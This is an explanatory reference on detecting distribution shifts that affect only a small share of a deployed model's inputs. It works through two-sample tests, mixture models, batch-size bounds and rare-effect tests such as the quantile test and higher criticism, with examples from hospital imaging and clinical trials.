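# Detecting distribution shifts that affect only a rare group of inputs

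## What a shift test compares, and what it means for a shift to affect few inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to validate a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a lender may begin to attract younger applicants, and the model's accuracy may fall as a result. Shift detection tries to notice such changes automatically, usually by comparing a batch of recent inputs with a sample from the validation period. This works best when most of the inputs have changed, and a shift is much harder to detect when it affects only a small share of them, such as one patient group or one kind of request, even if the model now fails badly on that share.

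### Monitoring without correct answers

The direct way to find out whether a model still works is to check its recent predictions against the correct answers, called labels. Often the labels are not available yet. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection, where a dispute or an investigation has to finish first, and at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, where the loan has to mature. In medicine, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, note that a diagnosis can take weeks or months to emerge and that few hospitals can afford to pay experts to label images continuously.

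Automation can also remove the source of the labels. When a radiologist reads every chest X-ray, the hospital can compare the radiologist's reports with the model's output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the hospital loses this comparison if the model reports normal X-rays on its own. The article suggests that radiologists could still read a random sample of the X-rays the model has classified as normal.

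Spot checks help, but a random sample of 200 images includes, on average, only two from a group that makes up 1% of patients. Sampling with fixed quotas can hide a change in the patient population. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks 90 male and 10 female cases every month because its patients are 90% male. If the population becomes 90% female and the hospital keeps the same quotas, the true rate of false alerts more than doubles, but the measured rate stays the same.

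Many organizations therefore monitor the inputs, which cost nothing extra to collect. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a program at the Mayo Clinic that covers 17 imaging algorithms with more than 10,000 runs a week. Staff track scanner settings and patient demographics, apply standard statistical tests to them, and receive an alert when a new scanner model appears. Such monitoring relies on the assumption, stated in *Time to Retrain?* (2024), that changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers often happen together.

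### The two-sample test

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to read chest X-rays, and 1% of the images come from patients with a rare lung disease. These images form a subgroup, a part of the input population that shares some property, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The hospital keeps a reference sample, with distribution P, of images from when it validated the classifier. The n most recent images form the deployment batch, with distribution Q. A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether the two sets came from the same distribution, that is, whether P = Q.

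*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in four steps, whose outline is the same for any data. The analyst first chooses a false-alarm rate α, the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. The analyst then computes the test statistic, a single number that measures the difference between the two samples, and calculates the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if P and Q were identical. If the p-value is below α, the test raises an alarm.

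Most studies set α at 5%. A hospital that tested once a week at that rate would get two or three false alarms a year even if its patients had not changed. A test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when a given shift has occurred. Power depends on the shift and the batch size, so the same test can have nearly perfect power against a broken scanner and almost none against a change in 1% of the patients. When power against a shift is low, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the shift has not occurred.

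An alarm shows that the data differ, but not that the difference is harmful. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that left every output the same to within rounding error. A test on those features still raised an alarm in all six trials.

### Three standard tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numerical feature at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap, across all values of the feature, between the share of reference images at or below that value and the same share in the deployment batch. An image has too many pixels for this to be practical, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, first compressed each image to a short list of features, 32 in several of their methods, or used the probabilities that a classifier assigned to each class.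 Testing K features gives K chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by reporting a shift only if at least one feature has a p-value below α/K, which is about 0.0016 for 32 features and α = 5%. The correction is valid however the features depend on one another, but it reduces the test's power. The compression can also discard the detail that changed.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a family of tests, handles all the features together. It starts from a similarity function, or kernel, that typically gives a value near 1 for two almost identical images and near 0 for two very different ones. The squared distance is then

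MMD² = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the batch) − 2 × (average similarity across the two).

If P and Q are the same, images resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. To decide whether it is close enough, analysts use a permutation test. They pool the images, split them at random into two new groups, recompute the distance, and repeat. Badea and colleagues, who used a fast approximation of MMD, compared 200 reference images with 200 recent ones and reshuffled them 999 times. If b of the reshuffled distances are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/1000.

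The classifier test trains a new classifier to distinguish reference images from deployment images. The analyst labels every reference image 0 and every deployment image 1, mixes them, trains the classifier on one part, and scores it on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than guessing. With 1,000 held-out images, guessing yields an accuracy above roughly 52.6% only one time in twenty, so a higher score counts as an alarm at α = 5%. The method needs no choice of kernel, but images used for training cannot be used for testing. This matters for rare cases because a deployment batch of 1,000 contains about ten images from the 1% subgroup, and after an even split the new classifier has about five of them to learn from.

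### A small shift as a mixture

The usual way to describe a shift that affects few inputs is a mixture model:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

Each deployment image comes from the familiar distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution R with probability ε, the affected share. R need not be close to P, so its images may look very different from the rest. The shift is small only in the sense that few images come from R.

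Subtracting P from both sides gives Q − P = ε(R − P). A test that compares whole samples therefore has to detect a difference only ε times as large as the difference between the new source and the old one. If ε is 1%, the true gap between cumulative distributions that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test estimates is at most 0.01 on any feature, even when no image from R could have come from P.

The same multiplication explains why a rare subgroup barely moves an average. Suppose the X-ray classifier's accuracy on the rare lung disease collapses from 90% to 50% and stays put for everyone else. Overall accuracy then falls by

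0.01 × (90 − 50) = 0.4 percentage points,

which few hospitals would notice among ordinary weekly fluctuations. Kore and colleagues saw something similar with labels in hand. When they added more patients from one hospital site, scores averaged over all diseases changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual diseases were more likely to respond.

Statisticians call the mixture problem contamination detection. Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024), in *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, study it in blood samples, where a machine measures cells one by one and a few tumor cells may be mixed with millions of normal ones. Their method uses known examples of the rare cells, so it can concentrate on the measurements that distinguish them. Without such examples, they note, the problem reduces to two-sample testing. People who monitor a deployed model usually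 lack these examples, because they can't collect data in advance from patients they don't expect.

The affected share, ε, can be larger than the rise in a subgroup's frequency. To simulate a 10% drift toward male patients in a batch of 500, Kore and colleagues drew 450 patients in the ordinary way and added 50 men. Here ε is 10%, but the ordinary patients already included men, so in a half-male population the share of men would rise only from 50% to 55%. The same method would raise a subgroup from 1% to 10.9%, almost the full ten points.

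### Four changes that are easy to confuse

In the hospital example, a shift can involve a rare subgroup in four ways, which differ in what an input test could detect.

The rare subgroup may become more common. For example, a hospital may open a specialist unit, raising the share of images from patients with the rare lung disease from 1% to 3%. Within the subgroup and outside it, X-rays look as they did before. Researchers call this subpopulation shift. In the mixture model, R is the subgroup's own distribution and ε is about 2%. Because only the proportions change, no single image is out of place. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) stresses that methods that search for individual outliers therefore cannot detect the shift.

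In localized drift, the subgroup instead stays at 1% while its inputs change, perhaps because the specialists switch to a low-dose scanning protocol for these patients. The mixture formula changes slightly because the new images replace the subgroup's old ones, so the unchanged background is the other 99% of patients rather than all of P. The difference between Q and P is still only 1% of the difference between the new images and the old.

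A rare subgroup that was absent from the reference sample may also appear. For chest X-ray models, COVID-19 patients were such a subgroup in March 2020, though they did not stay rare for long. A new subgroup can be the easiest of these changes to detect if its images fall where the reference distribution has practically none. Gaucher and colleagues show that if one can specify such a region in advance, a single observation inside it is enough to justify an alarm. This advantage disappears if the new patients' X-rays resemble those in the reference sample.

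Finally, the correct answers may change while the images do not. The specialists might lower the threshold at which they treat the rare disease, so that an X-ray that used to count as "no action" now counts as "refer." This is also localized drift, but in the labels. The unlabeled images have the same distribution before and after, so no test on them can detect the change, whatever the batch size. Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans. When only the relation between applicants and repayment changed, all four label-free monitors registered a difference of exactly zero in every time window.

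### Two meanings of "subgroup shift"

In some papers, "subgroup shift" means that the whole deployment batch comes from one subgroup, although the phrase suggests that a small group has changed or grown somewhat. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) used retinal photographs. In most of its simulations, the reference sample covered all patients, while the deployment batch contained only women, only people of one ethnicity, or only people with other eye diseases.

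The affected share in these simulations is 100%. People with other eye diseases made up 10% of the photographs in the dataset and 100% of the shifted batch, a far larger change than a rise from 1% to 3%. Such a shift can still be hard to detect if the subgroup's images look like everyone else's, as with patient sex in retinal photographs, but the difficulty then isn't caused by the rarity of affected cases. Detection rates from these simulations therefore cannot be applied to rare subgroups. Another experiment by Koch and colleagues is closer to the rare case. They kept the full range of patients in both samples and made low-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to enter the deployment batch.

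## How the required batch grows as the affected share shrinks

A small batch may contain no inputs affected by a rare shift. If 0.1% of a hospital's new X-rays come from a changed source, a batch of 100 images most likely includes none of them, and no test can tell that batch from an ordinary one. Every test therefore needs a batch large enough to be likely to include affected images. Most tests need a far larger batch than this minimum, and how much larger depends on how closely the affected images resemble ordinary ones and whether the hospital knows where to look for them.

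### A limit on every test

Under the mixture model Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, each input in the deployment batch is ordinary with probability 1 − ε. If the n inputs are independent, all of them are ordinary with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. An all-ordinary batch has the same distribution as a batch from before the shift, so a test raises an alarm on it with probability at most α. On all other batches the test can do no better than always raise an alarm. Adding the two cases gives

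power ≤ α(1 − ε)ⁿ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For an affected share of ε = 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of α = 5% and a batch of n = 100 images, power is at most about 14%. To reach 80% power, the hospital needs at least about 1,560 images, or 156 if the affected share is 1%. Better features, a larger reference sample or complete knowledge of R would not lower these minimum batch sizes.

The limit is slightly different for localized drift, where the change happens inside an existing subgroup with share π. A batch without any members of the subgroup is equally likely before and after the drift, with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. Alarms on such batches can add at most α to the power, so

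power ≤ α + 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ.

This bound is a little looser because all of a test's false alarms could in principle fall on batches without members of the subgroup. For π = 0.1%, the minimum batch size for 80% power falls from about 1,560 to about 1,390.

In both formulas, n is the number of independent inputs. If the hospital takes three images of each patient and the change affects either all of a patient's images or none, 300 images of 100 patients are subject to the same limit as 100 images of different patients.

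### When affected inputs carry a mark

Suppose the new source leaves a mark that ordinary images almost never have, such as a caption that new scanner software prints in one corner. The hospital can then raise an alarm as soon as a single image in the batch has the mark. Let q be the chance that an affected image has it. Each image in the batch is then marked with probability at least εq, and the test misses the shift with probability at most

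(1 − εq)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εqn).

If the hospital accepts a miss probability of δ, it needs

n ≈ ln(1/δ)/(εq).

For 80% power, δ is 0.2 and ln(1/δ) is 1.61. If 1% of images come from the new source and all of them have the mark, a batch of 161 images is enough, close to the 156 that any test would need at minimum. The required batch size doubles each time the affected share halves.

The mark also has to be rare among ordinary images. If a fraction α₁ of them have it, a batch of n ordinary images produces a false alarm with probability at most nα₁, so to keep this bound within α, the hospital needs α₁ ≤ α/n. For 161 images and α = 5%, at most one ordinary image in about 3,200 can have the mark. Because n grows as 1/ε, the tolerable rate shrinks in proportion to ε, so a mark rare enough to detect a 1% share may be too common to detect a 0.1% share.

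### When affected inputs resemble ordinary ones

Many changes leave no such mark. Suppose that 10% of ordinary X-rays show a hazy patch at the base of the lung, compared with 40% of X-rays from the new source. If the affected share ε is 1%, the rate of haze in the batch rises from 10% to 10.3%. A single hazy X-ray is almost no evidence of a shift, so the hospital has to compare rates. The difference in rates is proportional to ε, while the random variation in a measured rate shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the batch size. If ε halves, n must therefore quadruple to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio.

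The general version uses a score that is higher for images the new source produces more often:

T(x) = R(x)/P(x) − 1.

Over ordinary images, T averages zero. Its variance is the chi-squared divergence of R from P,

χ²(R‖P) = Σ (R(x) − P(x))²/P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible images. Over the shifted distribution Q, the average of T rises to εχ². The average over a batch of n images has a standard deviation of about √(χ²/n), so a test with false-alarm rate α raises an alarm when this average exceeds z₁₋α √(χ²/n). Here z₁₋α is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability α, which is 1.64 for α = 5%. To miss the shift with probability at most δ, the test needs εχ² to lie a further z₁₋δ standard deviations above that threshold. Solving for n gives

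n ≈ (z₁₋α + z₁₋δ)²/(ε² χ²(R‖P)).

For α = 5% and 80% power, the numerator is about 6.2. In the haze example, χ² = 0.3²/0.1 + 0.3²/0.9 = 1, so the hospital needs about 62,000 images when the affected share is 1%.

Dividing by P(x) gives more weight to signs that ordinary images rarely show. If only 1% of ordinary X-rays were hazy instead of 10%, χ² would be about 15 and the required batch would drop to about 4,000 images. If only 0.01% were hazy, the formula would give 39 images, which is too few because every test needs at least 156. The formula fails here because its derivation treats the average score as normally distributed. That is reasonable only if the batch contains many hazy images, and a batch of 39 would usually contain none. Haze this rare works as a mark, and the first law correctly gives about 400 images.

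### One theorem for both laws

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) prove both laws in a single theorem in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* They study companies that resell access to language models and may secretly send a share ε of requests to a cheaper model. Here, P and R are distributions of responses. They score each response by how untypical it is of the promised model, and a response that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a "tell," which serves as the mark.

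The theorem's first part gives the required batch size, n = ln(1/δ)/(εq), rounded up, and the second bounds false alarms by nα₁. Both depend on the same threshold. Raising it makes tells rarer among honest responses, but also among responses from the substitute. By the third part, the required batch grows as 1/ε if some threshold makes α₁ negligible compared with ε while keeping q well above zero. It grows as 1/ε² if no such threshold exists and the two models' responses overlap enough for χ² to be small.

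The proof also covers tests that use other scores. A test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between shifted and unshifted batches, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Zhang and colleagues show that this distance is at most ε√(nχ²). Every test therefore needs

n ≥ (1 − α − δ)²/(ε²χ²).

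In the original haze example, the bound is about 5,600 images, an eleventh of what the score test needs. A better test might need fewer images than the score test, but as ε shrinks, the required batch would still grow at the same rate.

An appendix works out the cases in between, for an auditor who raises an alarm at the first tell. Suppose that when the rate of tells among honest responses is α₁, the rate among the substitute's responses is about cα₁^κ. To control false alarms, the auditor sets α₁ = α/n. Substituting this into the first law gives a requirement that grows as ε^(−1/(1−κ)). If κ is 0, the substitute's tells don't become rarer as the threshold rises, and the requirement grows as 1/ε. It grows as ε^(−4/3) at κ = 1/4 and as 1/ε² at κ = 1/2. When κ exceeds 1/2 and ε is small, comparing averages takes fewer responses than waiting for a single tell.

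Both laws also follow from a known result about distinguishing two distributions, P and Q. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the best test needs about 1/H² samples, up to a constant factor, where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, or half the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all x. H² is about ε/2 for a perfect mark and about ε²χ²/8 for heavily overlapping distributions, so the required batch grows as 1/ε in the first case and 1/ε² in the second.

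These results describe an analyst who knows both P and R. A hospital that doesn't know what the new images look like cannot compute T, so it has to choose some other statistic. A simple choice is to compare the mean of one feature in two samples of equal size. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean rises by 1 in the affected share. The overall mean then rises by ε, and a two-sided test with α = 5% and 80% power needs about

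n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/ε² = 15.7/ε²

images per sample. That is about 1,570 for an affected share of 10%, 157,000 for 1% and 15.7 million for 0.1%. If the feature is normally distributed, χ² is e − 1, or about 1.72, and an analyst who knew P and R would need a single batch of about 36,000 images at a share of 1%. Complete knowledge of both distributions thus cuts the batch by a factor of about four but leaves the growth at 1/ε².

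### Why the standard tests follow the slower law

MMD, the distance based on pairwise similarities, follows the 1/ε² law even when affected inputs carry a perfect mark. As Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, explain, each distribution has a mean embedding, a function that gives the average similarity between any image and images drawn from that distribution. MMD is the distance between two such functions. Averages over a mixture are mixtures of averages, so if μ denotes the mean embedding,

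μ_Q = (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_R,

μ_Q − μ_P = ε(μ_R − μ_P),

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² MMD²(P, R).

If similarities lie between 0 and 1, MMD² between any two distributions is at most 2. When only a share ε of the images is affected, MMD² can rise to at most 2ε², however strange the new images look. For a share of 1%, that is 0.0002. When nothing has changed, the random variation in the estimate is proportional to 1/N, where N is the total number of images in the two samples. To detect the shift above this variation, ε² must exceed some multiple of 1/N, so N has to grow as 1/ε².

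Chatterjee and Bhattacharya study a mixture in which the affected share δ shrinks as the sample size N grows, with δ = h/√N for a fixed number h. They assume that χ²(R‖P), which they write as the variance of a density ratio, is finite. As N increases, the test's power approaches a limit that depends on h and rises toward 100% as h grows. Since h = δ√N, a test needs four times as many images to keep the same power when the share halves. Their main aim is to combine several kernels in one test, which raised power in all their simulations. The combined test's power still depends on N through h, so adding kernels can reduce the batch required at a given share but cannot change how the batch grows as the share shrinks.

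The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the same problem. Even with a perfect mark, a 1% share produces a gap of at most 0.01, and the alarm threshold at α = 5%, about 1.36√(2/n), falls to 0.01 only when each sample has about 37,000 images. For the classifier test, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%, because the classifier can recognize only the marked 1% of deployment images. The usual alarm threshold falls to 50.5% at about 27,000 held-out images. A person who knew about the mark would need 161 images. Some tests, such as higher criticism, are designed to recover some of this lost sensitivity by concentrating on extreme values. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (2020) analyzes higher criticism, which the next section covers.

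Computing time is a further obstacle for MMD. The standard version compares every pair of images, so the work grows as n², or as 1/ε⁴ if n grows as 1/ε². Two samples of 157,000 images contain about 49 billion pairs, and a permutation test with 200 reshuffles computes the statistic 201 times. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022) avoid the reshuffling in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* by splitting each sample in two and comparing images only across the halves. They estimate that this reduces power by a factor of about √2 and makes the test hundreds of times faster. Faster variants that use only a small fraction of the pairs lose more power as the samples grow.

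### Knowing where to look

The hospital needs a much smaller batch if it can identify the affected subgroup. Suppose the mean of a feature rises by one standard deviation among patients with the rare lung disease, who make up 1% of patients, and each patient's record includes the diagnosis. The hospital can then test only the patients with the disease. Detecting a one-standard-deviation change takes about 16 of them per sample, and 1,570 ordinary admissions contain about that many. If the hospital pooled all patients, it would need 157,000 admissions per sample.

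The difference arises because the other 99% of patients add random variation to the overall mean but no signal. In the pooled comparison, the signal is proportional to π, the subgroup's share, and the noise is proportional to 1/√n, so the required n grows as 1/π². Within the subgroup, the signal keeps its full size and the noise is proportional to 1/√(πn), so the required n grows only as 1/π.

Knowing the subgroup also helps when it becomes more common. To detect that the disease has doubled from 1% to 2% of patients, the hospital needs about 2,300 patients per sample. A doubling adds πn patients to the subgroup's count, which has a standard deviation of about √(πn) from batch to batch. The increase divided by the standard deviation is therefore about √(πn), and keeping this ratio fixed as π shrinks again requires n to grow as 1/π.

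This depends on the rise being large compared with the subgroup's original share. A rise of 0.1 percentage points doubles the share of a subgroup that starts at 0.1%, and the hospital would need about 23,500 patients per sample to detect it. Detecting the same rise in a subgroup that starts at 10% would take about 1.4 million patients per sample.

The table compares these cases at 80% power and α = 5%. The first two rows give the size of the deployment batch, and the other rows give the size of each of two equal samples.

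| Situation | 10% share | 1% share | 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any test, new source | 15 | 156 | 1,560 |
| Perfect mark, known in advance | 16 | 161 | 1,610 |
| Known subgroup, mean changes by one standard deviation | 157 | 1,570 | 15,700 |
| Known subgroup doubles from this share | 200 | 2,300 | 23,500 |
| Unknown subgroup, mean changes by one standard deviation | 1,570 | 157,000 | 15.7 million |

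The same dilution occurs in clinical trials when only some patients can respond to a drug. In 2019 guidance, the US medicines regulator, the FDA, compares a trial open to everyone with a trial limited to patients who have a marker that predicts response. If patients without the marker get no benefit, the open trial needs 1.8 times as many participants when 75% of patients have the marker, 4 times as many at 50%, and 16 times as many at 25%. These ratios are 1/ε², where ε is the share of patients with the marker. One example in the guidance is trastuzumab, a drug for the roughly one quarter of breast cancers that have too much of a protein called HER2. It extended survival by about five months in these patients, and the FDA estimates the effect in an unselected trial at less than two months.

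If 25% of patients qualify for a limited trial, it must screen about four for each one it enrolls, so it reduces the number screened by a factor of 4 rather than 16. Similarly, a hospital monitoring for a shift has to wait for patients with the rare disease to arrive. Knowing the subgroup therefore slows the growth of the required batch from 1/ε² to 1/ε but doesn't eliminate it.

The FDA's ratios assume that the marker identifies patients without error. Suppose instead that the hospital's records flag every patient with the 1% disease but also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. About half of the flagged patients then have the disease, which halves the measured change. To detect this smaller change, the hospital needs four times as many flagged patients, but it also flags twice as many, so the required sample doubles from 1,570 to about 3,100. That is still far fewer than it would need with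 no record of the subgroup. The same arithmetic applies to accuracy within a subgroup if labels are available, as a later section discusses.

### How large the reference sample has to be

To raise an alarm at the first marked image, the hospital has to know that the mark is rare among ordinary images. If it checks N reference images and finds no mark, the true rate could still be above zero. A rate of p would produce no marks with probability (1 − p)^N, which is 5% when p is about 3/N, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/N. This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no trial participant experienced. The rule also applies within subgroups. If a mark is absent from 10,000 reference images, its overall rate is probably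 below 0.03%, but if only 100 of those images come from the rare disease, its rate among them could be as high as 3%.

Combining the rule with the condition α₁ ≤ α/n gives N ≥ 3n/α. At α = 5%, the reference sample must be 60 times as large as the deployment batch, so the batch of 161 images that detects a perfect mark at a 1% share needs about 9,700 reference images. At a 0.1% share, about 97,000 are needed. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many queries a given reference sample allows. With 1,000 reference responses, an auditor can certify the 5% false-alarm rate for at most 16 queries. With 3,000 the limit is 50 queries, and with 10,000 it is 166. They conclude that a few thousand reference responses support the 1/ε law only for affected shares of about 10% or more.

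A small reference sample can easily mislead because it is likely to miss a rare feature even when that feature occurs in the population. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* examined RNA features that might distinguish liver cancer from normal tissue. In its screen, 981 candidates seemed to be absent from normal tissue, but a calculation based on the rule of three supported the absence of only 8 under one criterion and 25 under another.

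A hospital with a small reference sample can wait for more marked images. Suppose it has two samples of equal size and finds five marked images, all in the deployment batch. If nothing had changed, each marked image would be equally likely to come from either sample, so the chance of this result would be at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. At an affected share of 1%, the hospital needs about 670 images per sample for an 80% chance of finding five marked images. This is about four times the batch of 161, but about a fourteenth of the 9,700 reference images.

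When affected inputs resemble ordinary ones, a small reference sample limits detection however large the deployment batch is, because the reference mean remains uncertain. With 10,000 reference images, a hospital can reliably detect a one-standard-deviation change only if it affects at least about 2.8% of images. Gaucher and colleagues prove a similar result for their test of blood samples, whose guarantee covers contaminated shares above a multiple of √(1/n) + √(1/n⁰), where n⁰ is the size of the reference sample. Even with known examples of the rare cells, the smallest detectable share shrinks only with the inverse square roots of the two sample sizes.

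### Pooling batches over time

A hospital that can't get more images per week can combine several weeks into one batch. At 1,000 images a week, it would collect 161 images in about a day and 2,300 in a little over two weeks. Collecting 157,000 would take three years, during which the model would keep making errors on the affected patients.

Pooling also mixes images from before and after the change. Three weeks after a shift begins, the affected share in a 12-week batch is a quarter of the share in the latest three weeks. The larger batch has less random variation, but its signal-to-noise ratio is still half that of the three-week batch. Long batches therefore work best for changes that persist, and short batches for changes that are large and recent.

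Testing repeatedly requires a correction, because weekly tests at α = 5% on separate batches have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Dividing α by 52, again a Bonferroni correction, lowers that chance to at most 5%. For tests that follow the 1/ε² law, this raises the required batch by a factor of only about 2.2. If the hospital tests overlapping batches, such as the latest 12 weeks of data every week, the correction remains valid but is stricter than necessary.

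The correction increases the data requirement more for an alarm that responds to a single marked image. It lowers the tolerable rate of marks among ordinary images by a factor of 52, which raises the reference sample needed to certify that rate from about 9,700 to about 500,000 images. At an affected share of 1%, waiting for two marked images in the same batch raises the batch size from 161 to about 300 images but reduces the reference sample to about 20,000, because two accidental marks are much less likely than one.

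In this example, an unknown subgroup again changes by one standard deviation, and the hospital collects 1,000 images a week, uses a reference sample as large as each batch, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per year. Weekly tests reach 80% power only if the affected share is at least about 19%. Quarterly tests reach it at about 4.1%, and a single yearly test at about 1.7%. The hospital could run all three and divide the 5% equally among them, which would raise these minimum shares only to about 20%, 4.6% and 2.0%. Changes affecting a large share of patients would then trigger an alarm within about a week, and those affecting smaller shares within a quarter or a year, but a change confined to 1% of patients would usually go undetected.

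## Tests designed for changes in a small share of cases

Medical statisticians studied how to detect effects in a small share of cases long before machine-learning models were monitored, because a drug may help only a few of the patients who take it. Their tests focus on the highest scores in the two samples, where a few strongly affected cases stand out most. They can detect shares far too small for a test of averages, but only if the affected cases are extreme on some measured score.

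### Treatments that help only some patients

*Comparing Two Samples* (O'Brien, 1985) describes a Mayo Clinic trial in which 29 patients with a chronic nerve disease received either a blood-plasma treatment or a sham version. The investigators expected only a minority to benefit but could not predict which patients. The usual test, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, ranks all patients by improvement and adds up the ranks of the treated group. It gave a p-value of 0.25, which is no evidence of a benefit.

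Yet the five patients who improved most had all received the real treatment. With 15 of the 29 patients in that group, the probability of this happening by chance is

15/29 × 14/28 × 13/27 × 12/26 × 11/25 ≈ 2.5%.

O'Brien considered this count somewhat ad hoc and preferred to fit a curve relating a patient's improvement to the odds of having had the real treatment. The curve gave a p-value of 0.027. It can also bend upward at both ends, so it can detect an exposure that raises a measurement in some people and lowers it in others. O'Brien compared a body measurement in 262 males whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy and 274 whose mothers had not. The rank-sum test gave a p-value of 0.59, while the curve fitted to the same ranks gave 0.028.

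Good proposed a test for partial response in 1979. In 1987, Johnson, Verrill and Moore proposed the quantile test, a general procedure based on counting top scores.

### The quantile test

The quantile test assumes the mixture model used throughout this reference, and also that the affected cases tend to score higher than the rest. *Two-Sample Rank Test to Detect a Shift in a Proportion*, a manual page for the EnvStats statistics package, describes the steps. The analyst pools the two samples, ranks the values, and counts how many of the highest come from the new sample. The p-value is the probability of a count at least that large if the top values had come from the two samples at random.

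The manual's example compares 77 soil measurements of a pollutant from a cleaned-up site with 47 from an unpolluted reference area. The nine highest values all came from the site, which would happen by chance 1.1% of the time if the two areas had the same distribution. Many of the other site measurements were unremarkable, and at least one was too low for the instrument to detect.

The quantile test could also work in a hospital that scores how unusual each X-ray looks. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 reference images and 1,000 recent ones, the ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, and ten of the recent images score four standard deviations higher than they otherwise would. These ten images add about 5,000 to the rank sum, but its standard deviation from chance alone is about 12,900, so a one-sided rank-sum test at α = 5% has a power of only about 10%. The quantile test could raise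 an alarm if at least ten of the 13 highest scores belong to recent images. Its false-alarm rate is then 4.6%, and its power is nearly 90% because about nine of the ten affected images reach the top 13.

The rank-sum test does better when the change is small and affects every recent image. If all 1,000 recent images score 0.12 standard deviations higher, each adds a little to the rank sum, and the test has a power of about 84%. The quantile test has a power of only about 14%, because the expected number of recent images in the top 13 rises only from 6.5 to about 7.6. Most of the evidence in this case is in the other 1,987 images, which the quantile test doesn't use. In simulations by Johnson, Verrill and Moore, the quantile test did better than the rank-sum test when the affected part of a normal sample shifted by at least two standard deviations.

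In *Statistical Methods for Evaluating the Attainment of Cleanup Standards*, written for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Gilbert and Simpson (1992) advise running both tests on each part of a polluted site because the analyst rarely knows which kind of change to expect. They add a third test, which requires further cleanup if any single measurement exceeds a fixed limit, much as a marked image triggers an alarm. Running three tests produces more false alarms than running one. According to EnvStats, the EPA guidance recommends taking more samples after a positive result instead of making each test stricter. A hospital could likewise check a second batch before acting on an alarm.

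Running both tests does not guarantee good results. *Performance of Statistical Tests for Site Versus Background Soil Comparisons* (Englund, 2007) began with doubts about the rank-sum test at an army base in Alabama. The test uses ranks, which limit the influence of outliers but also make it insensitive to pollution in a few spots. Englund simulated realistic soils and found that most of the tests performed erratically across cases. The best test depended on how the pollution was distributed and how the samples were taken.

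Other tests use all the ranks but give the highest ones much more weight. *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (Rosenbaum, 2007) describes weights that are nearly flat for low responses and then rise steeply. One way to get such weights is to take every possible group of five patients and count the groups in which a treated patient has the best result. Among 100 patients, the top patient then counts about 18 times as much as the patient ranked 50th, compared with twice as much in the rank-sum test. Earlier tests of this type could detect a treatment effect but gave no confidence interval for its size. Rosenbaum's method gives one, which would help a hospital judge whether a rare change is large enough to matter.

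### The detection boundary

The quantile test needs a cutoff, and the best cutoff depends on what share of cases changed and by how much, which the hospital does not know. The theory of sparse mixtures shows where in the data to look for such a change and whether any test can detect it. Yuri Ingster worked out the central result in the 1990s, and Donoho and Jin built a practical test on it in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2004).

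In the basic model, the hospital has n scores. Ordinary scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a share ε of the scores has mean Δ instead. The theory expresses both quantities in terms of n:

ε = n^(−β),

Δ = √(2r ln n).

A larger β means a rarer change, and a larger r means a stronger one. The interesting cases have β between 1/2 and 1 and r between 0 and 1, where the change is hard to detect from either the mean or the highest score. When β exceeds 1/2, fewer than √n images are affected, which is too few to move the mean noticeably under the 1/ε² law. The largest of n ordinary scores is close to √(2 ln n), so when r is below 1, a typical affected score is lower than the highest ordinary one.

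The detection boundary is the smallest r that allows detection at each β:

r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4,

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

If r is above the boundary, the best test's false-alarm rate and miss rate both approach zero as n grows. If r is below it, the two rates add up to at least 1 in the limit for every test, which is no better than ignoring the data. A hospital whose r is below the boundary needs more images or a score that better separates the affected ones, because no other test on the same scores would solve the problem.

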